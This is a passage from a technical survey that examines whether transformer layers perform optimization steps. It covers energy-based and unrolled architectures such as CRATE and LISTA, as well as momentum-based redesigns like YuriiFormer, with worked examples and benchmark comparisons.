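The trainable matrix η partly restores the freedom lost by tying the values, because W_O W_V now equals η times the tied matrix. This freedom conflicts with the guarantee that the energy decreases, because when normalization rescales each coordinate by its own trained factor, the proof requires η to be a positive multiple of the diagonal matrix of those factors.

Even then, a token's energy may rise at first, because the tokens before it are still moving. The first token has no predecessors, so its energy falls until its normalized vector settles. The second token then has a fixed context and settles too, then the third, and so on. Dehmamy and colleagues call this asymptotic stability. The argument holds only if there are enough iterations for each token to settle in turn, but the models they trained on web text run for only 6 or 12.

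### An approximate account of the standard block

All of these designs change the block to fit an energy. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, start from a simplified standard block and look for an energy that it approximately lowers. For attention they use

E_1 = −Σ_ij exp(−½‖x_i − x_j‖²) + ½ Σ_i ‖x_i‖²

which is low when tokens are close together and short. They replace this energy with a convex upper bound that touches it at the current tokens, then take a gradient step on the bound. With a suitable step size, the new x_i is a softmax-weighted average of all the tokens, apart from an extra factor exp(−½‖x_j‖²) in each weight. The factor cancels if layer normalization gives all the tokens the same length. Yang and colleagues prove that this step never raises E_1.

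The MLP has its own energy, and a transformer alternates between steps on attention's energy and steps on the MLP's. A step that lowers one energy may raise the other. Suppose the two energies are ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², so that their sum is smallest at x = 0, and every step has size 0.5. From x = 4, one step on each energy moves x to 2.5 and then to 0.75, and the sum falls from 17 to about 1.6. But from x = 0, the same two steps end at −0.25, and the sum rises from 1 to about 1.06. Repeating the two steps leads to a cycle between −1/3 and 1/3.

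Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this behaviour for smooth, strongly convex energies. The combined energy falls if the attention step is no larger than the MLP step, the MLP step is no larger than the inverse of the combined energy's largest curvature, and the tokens are far enough from the minimum. Closer to the minimum, the energy may fluctuate, but smaller steps shrink the region where the guarantee fails. The attention energy is not convex, so for the transformer they apply the theorem to a convex upper bound on that energy.

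Yang and colleagues treat ReLU, the activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, as a projection onto the vectors without negative entries. The energy then has to meet a further condition, a bound that compares the tokens with the gradient coordinate by coordinate. They concede that such conditions are hard to verify on real data.

Yang and colleagues' account covers attention followed by one matrix and an activation, with symmetric weights and the same matrices at every layer. It only partly covers the standard block, whose MLP has two matrices and whose weights are not symmetric. They leave asymmetric weights to future work, noting that wider symmetric networks can imitate asymmetric ones. The wider network would have an energy over its own vectors, which need not be an energy over the original tokens.

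### Energies measured in trained models

A proof that the energy falls may not apply to a trained network, because the network takes finite steps and its weights may not meet the proof's conditions. Yang and colleagues measured their energy in 12-layer models with symmetric weights, on 200 test texts from each of two sentiment-classification datasets. The energy fell on average at every layer, and it never reached the region where they expected fluctuations. The same happened in models with random weights, so the fall supports their analysis of the architecture but is not evidence that training produced an optimizer.

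Training could give the step sizes in Hu and colleagues' model either sign, so the energy could have risen. But both the attention energy and the MLP energy fell from iteration to iteration, on Sudoku puzzles and on small images. On Sudoku, they kept falling when the model ran for more iterations than in training. The average angle between tokens within a head grew from about 70° to nearly 90°, as expected if the tokens repel one another. This is stronger evidence than Yang and colleagues', because the decrease in energy depended on the learned step sizes.

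The results for NRGPT depend on η. Dehmamy and colleagues set it to the identity, trained a model on nested arithmetic with lists of numbers, and ran it for 30 iterations. Every token ended with a lower energy than it started with, although many energies rose temporarily. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (Dotlačil and Takmaz, 2026) studies a language model of the same design with six iterations and a learned η. On test sentences, the energy usually fell over the first few iterations and levelled off at the fifth, but changed sharply again at the sixth, which means the model had not settled into a minimum.

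Dotlačil and Takmaz also show that a token's attention energy can fall either because the token has better matches or because it attends to more tokens. The logarithm in the energy equals the average attention score plus the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely the weights are spread. For example, if every score is 1 and β = 1, the energy is −1.7 with two tokens to attend to and −3.3 with ten.

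These measurements all come from models built around an energy. The closest evidence from an ordinary trained transformer is a plot by Geshkovski and colleagues for ALBERT, a language model whose layers share their weights. On one paragraph from Wikipedia, the similarity between token vectors rose through the 24 layers, and rose further when they ran the model for 48. When B is the identity, rising similarity raises E_int, which fits the theory in which tokens attract each other. But they did not compute an energy from ALBERT's own matrices, and similarity can also rise for other reasons, such as the MLP adding much the same vector to every token.

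### Energy as the output of a network

Energy-Based Transformers (Gladstone et al., 2025) have a similar name but work differently. As Dehmamy and colleagues explain, these models use a standard transformer to compute an energy for a proposed prediction, then improve the prediction by lowering that energy. Each optimization step requires a complete pass through the network, whose layers need not be descent steps on any function.

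To train on a whole text in parallel without revealing the tokens to be predicted, Energy-Based Transformers also need separate copies of the observed and predicted tokens and specially adapted attention masks. NRGPT avoids this because each token's energy refers only to earlier tokens. Success with Energy-Based Transformers would show that optimizing predictions is useful, but would not be evidence that a transformer's layers are optimization steps.

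### Performance against ordinary transformers

The restrictions on the weights reduce performance, by an amount that depends on the task and the baseline. Most of these models run one block repeatedly, so part of any difference comes from sharing weights between layers rather than from the energy function. Looped transformers share weights in the same way, so they are the fairest baseline.

| Model and test | Energy-based model | Looped transformer | Transformer with separate layers |
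|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-SET, Sudoku boards solved | 54.7% | 49.3% | – |
| Hyper-SET, CIFAR-10 images | 84.6% (1.24 million parameters) | 84.6% (2.07 million) | – |
| Hyper-SET, ImageNet-100 images | 54.8% (1.24 million) | 57.8% (2.07 million) | – |
| NRGPT, loss on web text (lower is better) | 3.30 (128 million) | 3.08 (126 million) | 2.93 (124 million) |

With about as many parameters as the looped transformer, Hu and colleagues' model reached 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 56.0% on ImageNet-100. It was clearly worse at reconstructing masked images in the same number of iterations. Doubling the iterations and widening the MLP nearly closed that gap but required more computation.

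On web text, NRGPT's loss corresponds to a perplexity about 45% higher than the ordinary model's and 25% higher than the looped transformer's. At a fixed width, NRGPT (90 million parameters) and the looped transformer (85 million) had almost equal losses of 3.47 and 3.45. NRGPT also matched looped transformers on a small Shakespeare dataset and nearly matched them on the arithmetic task. Dehmamy and colleagues note that the versions with guaranteed descent do not necessarily perform best. NRGPT can also need up to twice the computation of a looped transformer with the same number of parameters.

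Xu and colleagues report the best results for language, perhaps because their layers keep separate weights. They compared models of 86 to 162 million parameters with Llama-type transformers. Tying the attention matrices halved the number of attention parameters and raised perplexity only slightly. Tying the MLP matrices hurt performance more, but widening the MLP to restore the original parameter count more than offset the loss.

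Xu and colleagues also found that taking a second gradient step within each layer consistently helped, and with two steps the tied attention could outperform the standard version. Running the same standard layer twice helped little or not at all, which suggests that the gain comes from holding the context fixed while the token moves, as the energy derivation requires. Three or more steps gave no consistent improvement. Models built entirely from two-step layers had fewer parameters than the Llama-type models and reached comparable perplexities. They have not tested the design beyond a few hundred million parameters, so its value for large language models is unknown.

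## What networks built from known solvers show about their layers

An older line of research starts from a complete optimization algorithm instead of an energy function. Researchers write a fixed number of the algorithm's iterations as the layers of a network, then train the network's parameters. They call this unrolling, and Monga, Li and Eldar's survey *Algorithm Unrolling* (2021) describes it as a general way to turn iterative methods into networks. Because the designers know the original algorithm, they can check how much of it remains after training.

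### Sparse coding and ISTA

Sparse coding describes an input x, such as a small patch of an image, as a combination of a few patterns. The patterns are the columns of a matrix D, called the dictionary, and the code z lists how much of each pattern to use. A good code consists mostly of zeros and makes Dz close to x. The usual objective is the one that Lasso minimizes:

E(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

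The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, minimizes it by repeating

z_(k+1) = h_θ(z_k + (1/L) Dᵀ(x − Dz_k))

Here L is at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. The expression in brackets is a gradient step on the squared error. The soft-thresholding function h_θ then moves every entry towards zero by θ = λ/L, stopping at zero, as in Bai and colleagues' Lasso construction.

For example, let the patterns be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the input be (2, 0), which is twice the first pattern. With λ = 0.2 and L = 1.6, the threshold is 0.125. Starting from zero, the gradient step gives (1.25, 0.75) and thresholding gives (1.125, 0.625). The second entry should be zero, but the first step uses both patterns because they overlap. ISTA takes eight iterations to bring that entry to zero. The code then approaches (1.8, 0), because the penalty keeps the first entry slightly below its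 true value of 2.

### Training the matrices

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, write the same iteration as

z_(k+1) = h_θ(W_1 x + W_2 z_k)

In ISTA, W_1 is (1/L)Dᵀ and W_2 is I − (1/L)DᵀD. The LISTA ("learned ISTA") network runs a fixed number of these iterations but learns W_1, W_2 and the thresholds. Every layer uses the same matrices. The training targets are optimal codes that a slower algorithm computed in advance.

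Gregor and LeCun compared LISTA with FISTA, a version of ISTA with momentum, on image patches of 10 by 10 pixels. To match the error of a single LISTA iteration, FISTA needed 18 iterations when the codes had 100 entries and 35 when they had 400.

The saving in computation is smaller for the longer codes. When the code has 400 entries, the product with W_2 takes 160,000 multiplications, while FISTA's two products with D and its transpose together take 80,000. Extra layers helped less than the first one. Going from one LISTA iteration to seven reduced the error on the longer codes only from 2.45 to 1.62.

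Moreau and Bruna (2016) explain how a network can beat FISTA even though FISTA is optimal among first-order methods for problems of this type. This optimality holds over the whole class of problems, and neither ISTA nor FISTA uses the distribution of the inputs, while LISTA only has to work on patches like those it was trained on. However, Gregor and LeCun state that LISTA is not guaranteed to reach the optimal code if it runs for more iterations than in training.

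### What training keeps of the algorithm

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, let every layer have its own matrices. They prove that if such a network recovers every sufficiently sparse code as the number of layers grows, the weights in late layers must approach

W_2 = I − W_1 D

and the thresholds must approach zero. The reason is fairly simple. Once a layer receives the correct code z, with x = Dz, it has to leave that code unchanged. This requires W_1Dz + W_2z = z for every sparse z, apart from the effect of the threshold.

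Building this weight coupling into every layer gives

z_(k+1) = h_(θ_k)(z_k + W_kᵀ(x − Dz_k))

This is ISTA with a trained matrix W_k in place of D and a separate threshold for each layer. Each layer still computes a correction from the residual x − Dz_k, but the correction's direction can change and need not follow the gradient of E. Chen and colleagues also trained a 16-layer network without imposing the coupling, and its weights and thresholds were closer to the predicted values in deeper layers.

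The coupled network can converge much faster than ISTA. After k iterations, ISTA's error is generally proportional to 1/k until the set of nonzero entries stops changing. Chen and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently sparse codes, some choice of weights and thresholds makes the network's error shrink exponentially with depth, down to a level set by the noise.

Their proof uses a W whose columns each have a dot product of 1 with their own pattern and the smallest possible overlap μ with the others. The threshold in each layer is just large enough to remove the interference this overlap causes, so entries that should be zero stay at zero. Without noise, each layer then multiplies the bound on the total error by (2s − 1)μ, where s is the number of nonzero entries. With μ = 0.1 and s = 3, the bound halves at every layer. With s = 6, the factor is 1.1, so the bound no longer guarantees that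 the error shrinks.

In the example, the columns (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) each have zero overlap with the other pattern, so a single step with no threshold gives exactly (2, 0). Zero overlap is possible only because the example has as many input dimensions as patterns. The main experiments by Chen and colleagues used 500 patterns in 250 dimensions, where μ can't be below about 0.045, so the proof covers at most 11 nonzero entries. Their test codes had about 50, and the trained networks still converged exponentially when there was no noise, so training found better weights than the proof explains.

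The matrix W in the proof depends only on the dictionary, so one can compute it without training data. *ALISTA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does this and trains only a step size and a threshold for each layer. A 16-layer network of the size above then has 32 trained numbers instead of about two million, and it performs about as well as networks with trained matrices. Much of the speed thus comes from a good fixed matrix and a good schedule of step sizes and thresholds. The GD++ account of linear transformers also has two numbers per layer, which makes it more plausible that such a short description can capture a trained solver.

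### Rising objectives and unfamiliar inputs

A network built from ISTA does not necessarily lower ISTA's objective, E. Chen and colleagues train their networks to recover the code that generated the input, which is usually not the minimum of E. In the example, E is 0.38 at ISTA's answer of (1.8, 0) and 0.40 at the true code (2, 0), so a layer that moves from ISTA's answer to the true code improves the answer but raises E. Anyone who tested this network by checking whether E falls at every layer would wrongly conclude that it is unrelated to ISTA.

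The trained thresholds also make the network depend on its training distribution, because they have to exceed the interference expected at each layer. If all the inputs become ten times larger, so does the interference, and entries that should be zero can pass the threshold. The network can then fail, much as regression transformers fail on larger labels. If the inputs become much smaller, the early layers set everything to zero, leaving fewer layers to find the code.

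*Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) restores convergence by adding a fallback to the learned solver. If a learned step makes too little progress, by a measure suited to the classical algorithm, the network takes a classical step instead. This guarantees convergence on unfamiliar inputs, although the network may then be no faster than the original algorithm. An ordinary transformer has no comparable check, so even if its layers approximate a solver, the solver's guarantees don't apply to it.

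### Iterative refinement in residual networks

Residual networks, a type of image classifier that predates transformers, also add each layer's output to a running vector, but their layers aren't derived from a solver. In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2017), Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber propose that groups of successive layers refine one estimate of the same features instead of computing new ones. This would explain why removing or swapping a layer in a trained residual network often does limited damage.

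Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, make the idea more precise. If a layer adds a small vector f_l(x_l), the final loss L changes by about

f_l(x_l)·∂L/∂x_l

Training lowers the loss, so it favours layers whose output points against the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. Jastrzębski and colleagues found this alignment in trained networks. The early layers changed the representation more, while the later ones mostly refined existing features.

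This argument applies to almost any network with residual connections, including transformers, so it doesn't identify a particular algorithm. It uses the training loss, which depends on the correct label. The network has no access to that label at test time, so it can't be computing the gradient of this loss. It can only have learned updates that tend to point in a useful direction.

### Deriving a transformer-like block from compression

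Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, apply unrolling to the transformer itself. Their model, CRATE, starts from an objective for the matrix Z, whose N columns are the token vectors. Each layer should increase

R(Z) − R_c(Z) − λ‖Z‖_0

The last term counts the nonzero entries. R(Z) estimates how many bits it takes to store the tokens to a precision ε:

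R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ)

where d is the length of a token vector. R_c(Z) is the corresponding estimate when one stores the tokens separately in several low-dimensional subspaces. If the columns of U_k are a basis for subspace k, with p columns each, and γ = p/(Nε²), then

R_c(Z) = ½ Σ_k log det(I + γ(U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ))

The objective, called sparse rate reduction, is large when the tokens are varied overall but each lies close to one of a few simple subspaces and has few nonzero entries.

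CRATE's layer takes two steps. The first is meant to lower R_c, whose gradient is

γ Σ_k U_kU_kᵀZ (I + γG_k)⁻¹

where G_k = (U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ) contains the dot products between all pairs of tokens within subspace k. For small γG_k, the inverse is close to I − γG_k. A descent step of size α then adds two terms to Z:

−αγ Σ_k U_kU_kᵀZ + αγ² Σ_k U_kU_kᵀZG_k

The first term shrinks the tokens. The second is linear attention, with one head per subspace and the same matrix for queries, keys and values. Yu and colleagues replace G_k with softmax(G_k), arguing that each token should attend mainly to tokens in its own subspace.

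The second step takes the place of the MLP. Computing the gradient of R(Z) is expensive, so they assume that a nearly orthogonal dictionary D can make the tokens sparse without changing R much. They then take one ISTA step, with the current tokens as both the input and the starting guess:

Z ← max(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ, 0)

The subspaces and dictionaries differ from layer to layer, and ordinary training on image classification sets them.

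### Whether CRATE optimizes its objective

Yu and colleagues measured R_c and the share of nonzero entries in models before and after training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both measures fell at most layers, and they fell more after training. A CRATE model with 22.8 million parameters classified 70.8% of the images correctly, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer of about the same size.

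However, Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a mistake in CRATE's attention step. The formula for the gradient step includes the shrinking term, but the layer leaves it out and only adds the attention output to Z, which increases R_c.

CRATE's step can raise R_c where a true gradient step would lower it. For one token with a single entry of 0.5, and γ = 1, R_c is ½ log(1 + 0.5²) = 0.112. With a step size of 0.1, a true gradient step moves the entry to 0.46 and lowers R_c to 0.096. With only one token, the softmax weight is 1, so CRATE's step moves the entry to 0.55 and raises R_c to 0.132. Hu and colleagues also found that R_c rose at every layer of a 12-layer, attention-only network with random subspaces.

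They then trained complete CRATE models on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured the whole objective. Before training, it improved over roughly the first nine layers and then got worse. They suspect that the thresholding step compensates for the attention step. During training, the objective got worse at nearly every layer. This conflicts with the improvement that Yu and colleagues reported, though that group used different data and measured two of the terms separately. The improvement before training must come from the architecture, like the falling energy that Yang, Huang and Wipf measured.

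Hu and colleagues also compared four versions of the attention step:

| Version | Attention step | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | As derived, without the shrinking term | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| CRATE-N | The same with the sign reversed, so that R_c falls | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| CRATE-T | CRATE-C with the output matrix transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| CRATE | CRATE-C with a separately trained output matrix | 86.7% | 62.4% |

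Correcting the sign helps, which is some evidence that the objective is useful. But the two most accurate versions don't follow the derivation, and transposing the output matrix has no justification in terms of compression. Still, across the trained models, the objective correlated better with the gap between training and validation loss than the other measures tested. Adding the objective to the training loss raised accuracy in every version, by 0.03 to 1.1 percentage points.

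CRATE also gained little from size at first, as more than tripling the number of parameters raised its ImageNet accuracy by only half a point. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) improved this with CRATE-α, which makes three changes to the thresholding block. The first, a dictionary with four times as many patterns and two ISTA steps starting from zero, added 5.3 points. A second dictionary D′, which turns the code back into a token vector, added 2.0, and a residual connection added 0.7. With more training data and smaller image patches, the largest classifier reached 85.1% accuracy.

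These changes bring back most of the ordinary MLP. With a single ISTA step from zero, the new block would be

Z ← Z + D′ max(ηDᵀZ − ηλ, 0)

which is a standard MLP with a wide hidden layer and separate input and output matrices. The second ISTA step is the main remaining difference. Yang, Li and colleagues maintain that the block keeps its mathematical interpretation, but this is doubtful once D′ differs from D. The code is still a sparse description of the token in terms of D, but the vector that the block adds is no longer the reconstruction that the objective calls for.

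On web text, a CRATE-α model with 120 million parameters reached a loss of 3.14, compared with 2.85 for a GPT-2 model of similar size. Its perplexity was therefore about 34% higher, although it had completed only 55% of its planned training.

### Requiring every layer to reduce the loss

If neither the architecture nor ordinary training ensures descent, one can make it a condition of training. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, require each layer to satisfy

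average loss after layer l ≤ (1 − α) × average loss after layer l − 1

The loss here is the ordinary task loss, such as the error in classifying a text. All layers share one readout, which turns each layer's output into a prediction. Each layer has a penalty weight that grows while the layer violates its condition and shrinks once the layer meets it. With α = 0.2, twelve layers would have to reduce the loss to about 7% of its initial value.

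With ordinary training, by contrast, the loss in a 24-layer RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) trained to classify film reviews stayed high until the last few layers and jumped at layer 19. Without the constraint, the loss didn't fall steadily even in DUST, a video model whose architecture comes from a sparse-coding solver. So a transformer can be accurate without improving its prediction at every layer.

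The readout gives weaker evidence about what the middle layers compute. Ordinary training fits it only to the last layer, so a middle layer may contain a good prediction in a form the readout can't decode. The layers might also reduce some other quantity, such as an in-context loss.

The constraint had little effect on accuracy under familiar conditions, but it often made models more robust. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues added random noise to the word embeddings of the film reviews. When the noise was 1.65 times the embeddings' standard deviation, RoBERTa's accuracy was 65% without the constraint and more than 75% with α = 0.5. The constrained model also did better when they replaced random characters and deleted words. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without the constraint and used another language model to compare the answers. The constrained version won half the comparisons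 without noise and 70% with strong noise.

The benefit was not universal. A small transformer built from an energy function gained nothing on text classification. In the main video denoising comparison, constrained models did better in five of nine settings, about equally well in three, and slightly worse in one. Some training runs never met the constraints, and the resulting models performed very badly.

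It is also unclear whether descent itself causes the robustness. The constraint trains every layer to make a prediction, which ordinary training does only for the last layer, and this could be the cause instead. Training a model to predict from every layer, without requiring the loss to fall between layers, would separate the two explanations. Even when the loss falls on average, it may not fall at every layer for each input. In a constrained RoBERTa model with α = 0.2, the loss on individual reviews fell at only 71% of the steps from one layer to the next.

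## Transformers redesigned from faster optimizers

If a transformer's layers are gradient steps, a better optimizer should suggest a better layer. Several groups have tested this idea on language models, keeping attention and the MLP largely unchanged but altering how their outputs enter the residual stream. A redesigned model can also improve for unrelated reasons, such as extra parameters, so the experiments need to control for these.

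### Attention and the MLP as two gradients

In YuriiFormer, Zimin and colleagues take all the token vectors X as the variable and the sum of the attention and MLP energies as the objective. Attention and the MLP act as gradient oracles, which are procedures that return a gradient at any given point.

There are two natural ways to combine the oracles. A parallel layer evaluates both at the same point:

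X ← X + Attn(X) + MLP(X)

A standard layer applies them in turn, which numerical analysts call Lie–Trotter splitting. This method approximates a process driven by the sum of two forces by following one force at a time. In the earlier example with the energies ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)², two steps of size 0.5 taken in turn moved x from 4 to 0.75. A parallel step of the same size moves x from 4 to the minimum at 0.

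Only the parallel layer matches gradient descent on the summed energy, but it produced slightly worse language models in Zimin and colleagues' experiments.

### Adding momentum between layers

Gradient descent computes each step from the current gradient alone. Nesterov's accelerated method, from 1983, also uses a velocity that accumulates previous steps, and it evaluates the gradient slightly ahead in the direction of travel. On smooth convex losses, its error after t steps falls in proportion to 1/t², compared with 1/t for gradient descent. For example, on the shallow loss 0.05x², which has its minimum at x = 0, three steps of gradient descent from x = 1 with a step size of 1 reach 0.73. Nesterov's method reaches 0.63 if each step keeps half the previous velocity and evaluates the gradient ahead by that same amount.

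YuriiFormer carries a velocity V for every token from layer to layer, next to the residual stream. Leaving out normalization, the two kinds of layer are:

| Part of the layer | Standard transformer | YuriiFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | X ← X + Attn(X) | V ← βV + γ Attn(X + μV), then X ← X + V |
| MLP | X ← X + MLP(X) | V ← β′V + γ′ MLP(X + μ′V), then X ← X + V |

Training sets the numbers β, γ and μ separately for each part of each layer. The model also normalizes V after every update.

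Zimin and colleagues compared the designs with nanoGPT, a standard GPT-2-type model, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. All models saw the same batches in the same order. The lowest validation losses were:

| Data and nominal size | Standard, parallel | Nesterov, parallel | Standard, in turn | Heavy ball, in turn | Nesterov, in turn |
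|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 124 million | 1.107 | 1.101 | 1.106 | 1.083 | 1.078 |
| OpenWebText, 124 million | 3.014 | 2.959 | 2.990 | 2.925 | 2.920 |
| OpenWebText, 354 million | 2.770 | 2.726 | 2.758 | 2.705 | 2.702 |

On OpenWebText, Nesterov momentum lowers perplexity by about 7% in the smaller model and 5% in the larger one. It also raises accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, from 30.0% to 31.8% in the smaller model and from 35.5% to 36.8% in the larger one. Heavy ball, an older method that keeps the velocity but has no lookahead, does almost as well, so nearly all the gain comes from the velocity rather than the lookahead.

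### Optimizers that did not help

*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (Gai, Huang and Wu, 2026) keeps the same variable and essentially the same objective but tries more optimizers. Its best model, TMMFormer, uses the triple momentum method, which multiplies the velocity by one more trained number before adding it to X. In 12-layer models on OpenWebText, the loss was 3.008 for the standard transformer, 2.945 with heavy ball, 2.941 for YuriiFormer and 2.934 for TMMFormer. Heavy ball, the simplest form of momentum, thus gives about 85% of the total gain.

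The results for Adam and Muon are more surprising, because both are popular methods for training transformers' weights. Adam divides each coordinate of the step by its recent typical size. Muon treats the step as a matrix and makes its singular values roughly equal, so that no direction dominates. Gai and colleagues applied both kinds of rescaling to the layers' updates, with and without momentum:

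| OpenWebText loss | No rescaling | Adam-type rescaling | Muon-type rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 3.008 | 3.015 | 3.033 |
| With momentum | 2.945 | 2.991 | 3.010 |

Rescaling made the model worse in every case. A more elaborate method, SOAP, lowered the loss on TinyStories from 1.157 to 1.143, but its OpenWebText run never finished.

Gai and colleagues argue that normalization makes Adam's rescaling redundant. If the coordinates of an update have similar typical sizes, dividing by those sizes hardly changes its direction, and the normalization that follows removes any change in length. This could explain why Adam-type rescaling brings no gain, but not why it loses most of the benefit of momentum. A plausible reason is that Adam suits the noisy gradients of training, and a forward pass has no such noise. Whatever the reason, an optimizer's success in training is a poor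 predictor of how well it works as a layer.

### Momentum or extra parameters

YuriiFormer and TMMFormer initialize the velocity from a second embedding table, which gives every token another trained vector. This table adds about 39 million parameters to the smaller models, nearly a third of their size. YuriiFormer's nominal count of 124 million excludes these parameters.

Gai and colleagues tested the effect of size by widening a standard transformer to 163 million parameters. On TinyStories its loss was 1.145, compared with 1.158 for the normal width and 1.127 for TMMFormer, so the extra width closed about 40% of the gap. They also trained an 18-layer standard model with 167 million parameters. It reached about 1.130, which would close roughly 90% of the gap, but interruptions disrupted the run and they draw no conclusion from it. The deeper model also needs more computation. If the result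 holds up, 12 layers with momentum would do about as well as 18 without, as expected of a faster optimizer. But it would also contradict the claim that parameter count can't explain most of the gain.

Neither control isolates the effect of the second embedding table, and neither does the comparison of optimizers, because all three models with momentum have the table and the three without momentum don't. The Muon result shows that the table alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, though rescaling may have cancelled one. Gai and colleagues leave to future work the decisive experiment, which would test momentum without the table and the table without momentum.

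Indirect evidence comes from Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer*, whose velocity starts at zero and needs no table. Their variable is a single token's vector, with the other tokens fixed, and their objective is a log-sum-exp energy like the one in the Hopfield derivation. They trained models with 30 to 300 million parameters on MiniPile, a small general text collection, and kept parameter counts within about 2% of standard attention. After three passes through the data, the losses were:

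| Attention | 160 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.559 | 2.440 |
| Momentum | 2.551 | 2.426 |
| Nesterov | 2.551 | 2.424 |
| Newton-type | 2.547 | 2.434 |

The gains from momentum are small, between 0.008 and 0.016, while the models with an extra table gain 0.05 to 0.07 on OpenWebText. This suggests that the table contributes much of the improvement in those models, but the comparison is rough. The data differ, and Ren and colleagues compute β from the token and don't normalize the velocity. They also trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. When Gai and colleagues switched from a mixture of Muon and AdamW to AdamW alone, TMMFormer's advantage on OpenWebText fell from 0.074 to 0.041.

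Skip connections offer another explanation. Ren and colleagues show that momentum is equivalent to adding the outputs of earlier layers again with fixed weights. If f_0, f_1 and f_2 are the outputs of three successive layers and β is 0.5, the final vector is

x_3 = x_0 + 1.75f_0 + 1.5f_1 + f_2

A standard transformer gives all three outputs a weight of 1. Amplifying early layers may help for reasons unrelated to optimization. A model that learns the weights in this sum freely would test that, but none of these comparisons includes one.

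### A Newton step that changes sign

Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, can be far faster than momentum. Ren and colleagues' transformer based on it had the lowest loss of their four models at 160 million parameters but the smallest improvement at 300 million. At both sizes, it was less accurate than standard attention at predicting the last word of each passage in the LAMBADA test.

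The weak result is little evidence about Newton's method, because the layer barely implements it. For the dot-product form of the energy that Ren and colleagues use, the curvature is never positive, so Newton's method moves towards a maximum. On the function −½x², for instance, gradient descent from x = 1 moves outwards and lowers the value, while a Newton step jumps to the maximum at 0. Ren and colleagues drop the minus sign, on the grounds that the trained matrices can absorb it. They then keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, add the identity to it, and measure curvature on the values instead of the keys. The resulting attention shrinks the coordinates on which the attended tokens disagree. This may be a sensible layer, but no theorem about Newton's method applies to it.

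### Loops that predict their own target

*Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to looped transformers. The variable being optimized is the hidden state y that passes from loop to loop. The objective is a local loss that compares y with a target t, which is the output of the looped layers.

This makes the basic claim true by definition. An ordinary loop replaces y with a new value t. If t stays fixed during the step, this is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −y·t, with weight decay that erases the old y. It is also a step of size 1 on ½‖y − t‖² without weight decay, so the update doesn't determine the objective. The update also doesn't imply progress towards anything, because each step can reach its target exactly while the target keeps moving. For example, a layer that doubles its input takes y from 1 to 2, 4 and 8.

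The framework makes a testable prediction for more complicated loops. The existing HyperLoop design keeps four parallel copies of the hidden state. It feeds a weighted sum of them to the layers and adds the output back to each copy with separate weights. If the loop were a gradient step, the chain rule would require it to use the same weights to read from the copies and write to them. Huang and colleagues imposed this restriction, and average accuracy on six commonsense tests rose from 58.9% to 59.5%, with fewer parameters. A similar change to another looped model, Parcae, raised its average from 59.1% to 59.3%. Training loss also fell for both models.

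This is stronger evidence for the optimization view than a gain from added components would be, because the restriction that helped came from the theory. In the energy-based models, by contrast, tying weights usually reduced performance. But the differences are small, each comparison is based on one training run, and HyperLoop's accuracy on the harder set of ARC science questions fell from 38.4% to 35.2%.

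Huang and colleagues also designed a loop, OperLoop, which uses the squared-error objective, a trained weight decay and a step size that shrinks from loop to loop. They compared it with a standard model that has 5 billion parameters, 600 million of them active for each token. OperLoop has 56% as many parameters and used the same amount of training computation. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was worse (13.9 compared with 13.1), but it averaged higher on six mathematics, coding and reasoning scores (25.6 compared with 23.9). In a comparison with a 10-billion-parameter model, OperLoop averaged 37.5 and the other model averaged 36.4.

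In the ablations, the optimizer accounts for only part of this gain. The average fell from 25.6 to 24.8 with the simpler dot-product objective, and to 24.4 with a fixed step size. A step size free to rise or fall scored lower still, at 24.0, although it can behave almost identically to a fixed one. Differences of this size may be partly noise. Running six loops instead of three had a much larger effect, raising the average from 25.6 to 31.9 for OperLoop and from 22.7 to 29.8 for HyperLoop, but it used 1.67 times the computation of the standard model.

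### From a better layer back to the standard one

A successful redesign is weak evidence about the transformer that inspired it, because training fits all the weights to the new update rule. For example, another of Zimin and colleagues' designs takes its update from the simulation of physical systems and *subtracts* the outputs of attention and the MLP from the velocity. Its loss on TinyStories was 1.080, almost the same as YuriiFormer's 1.078. Training can reverse the sign of the output matrices, so a low loss doesn't show whether the model lowers an energy or raises it.

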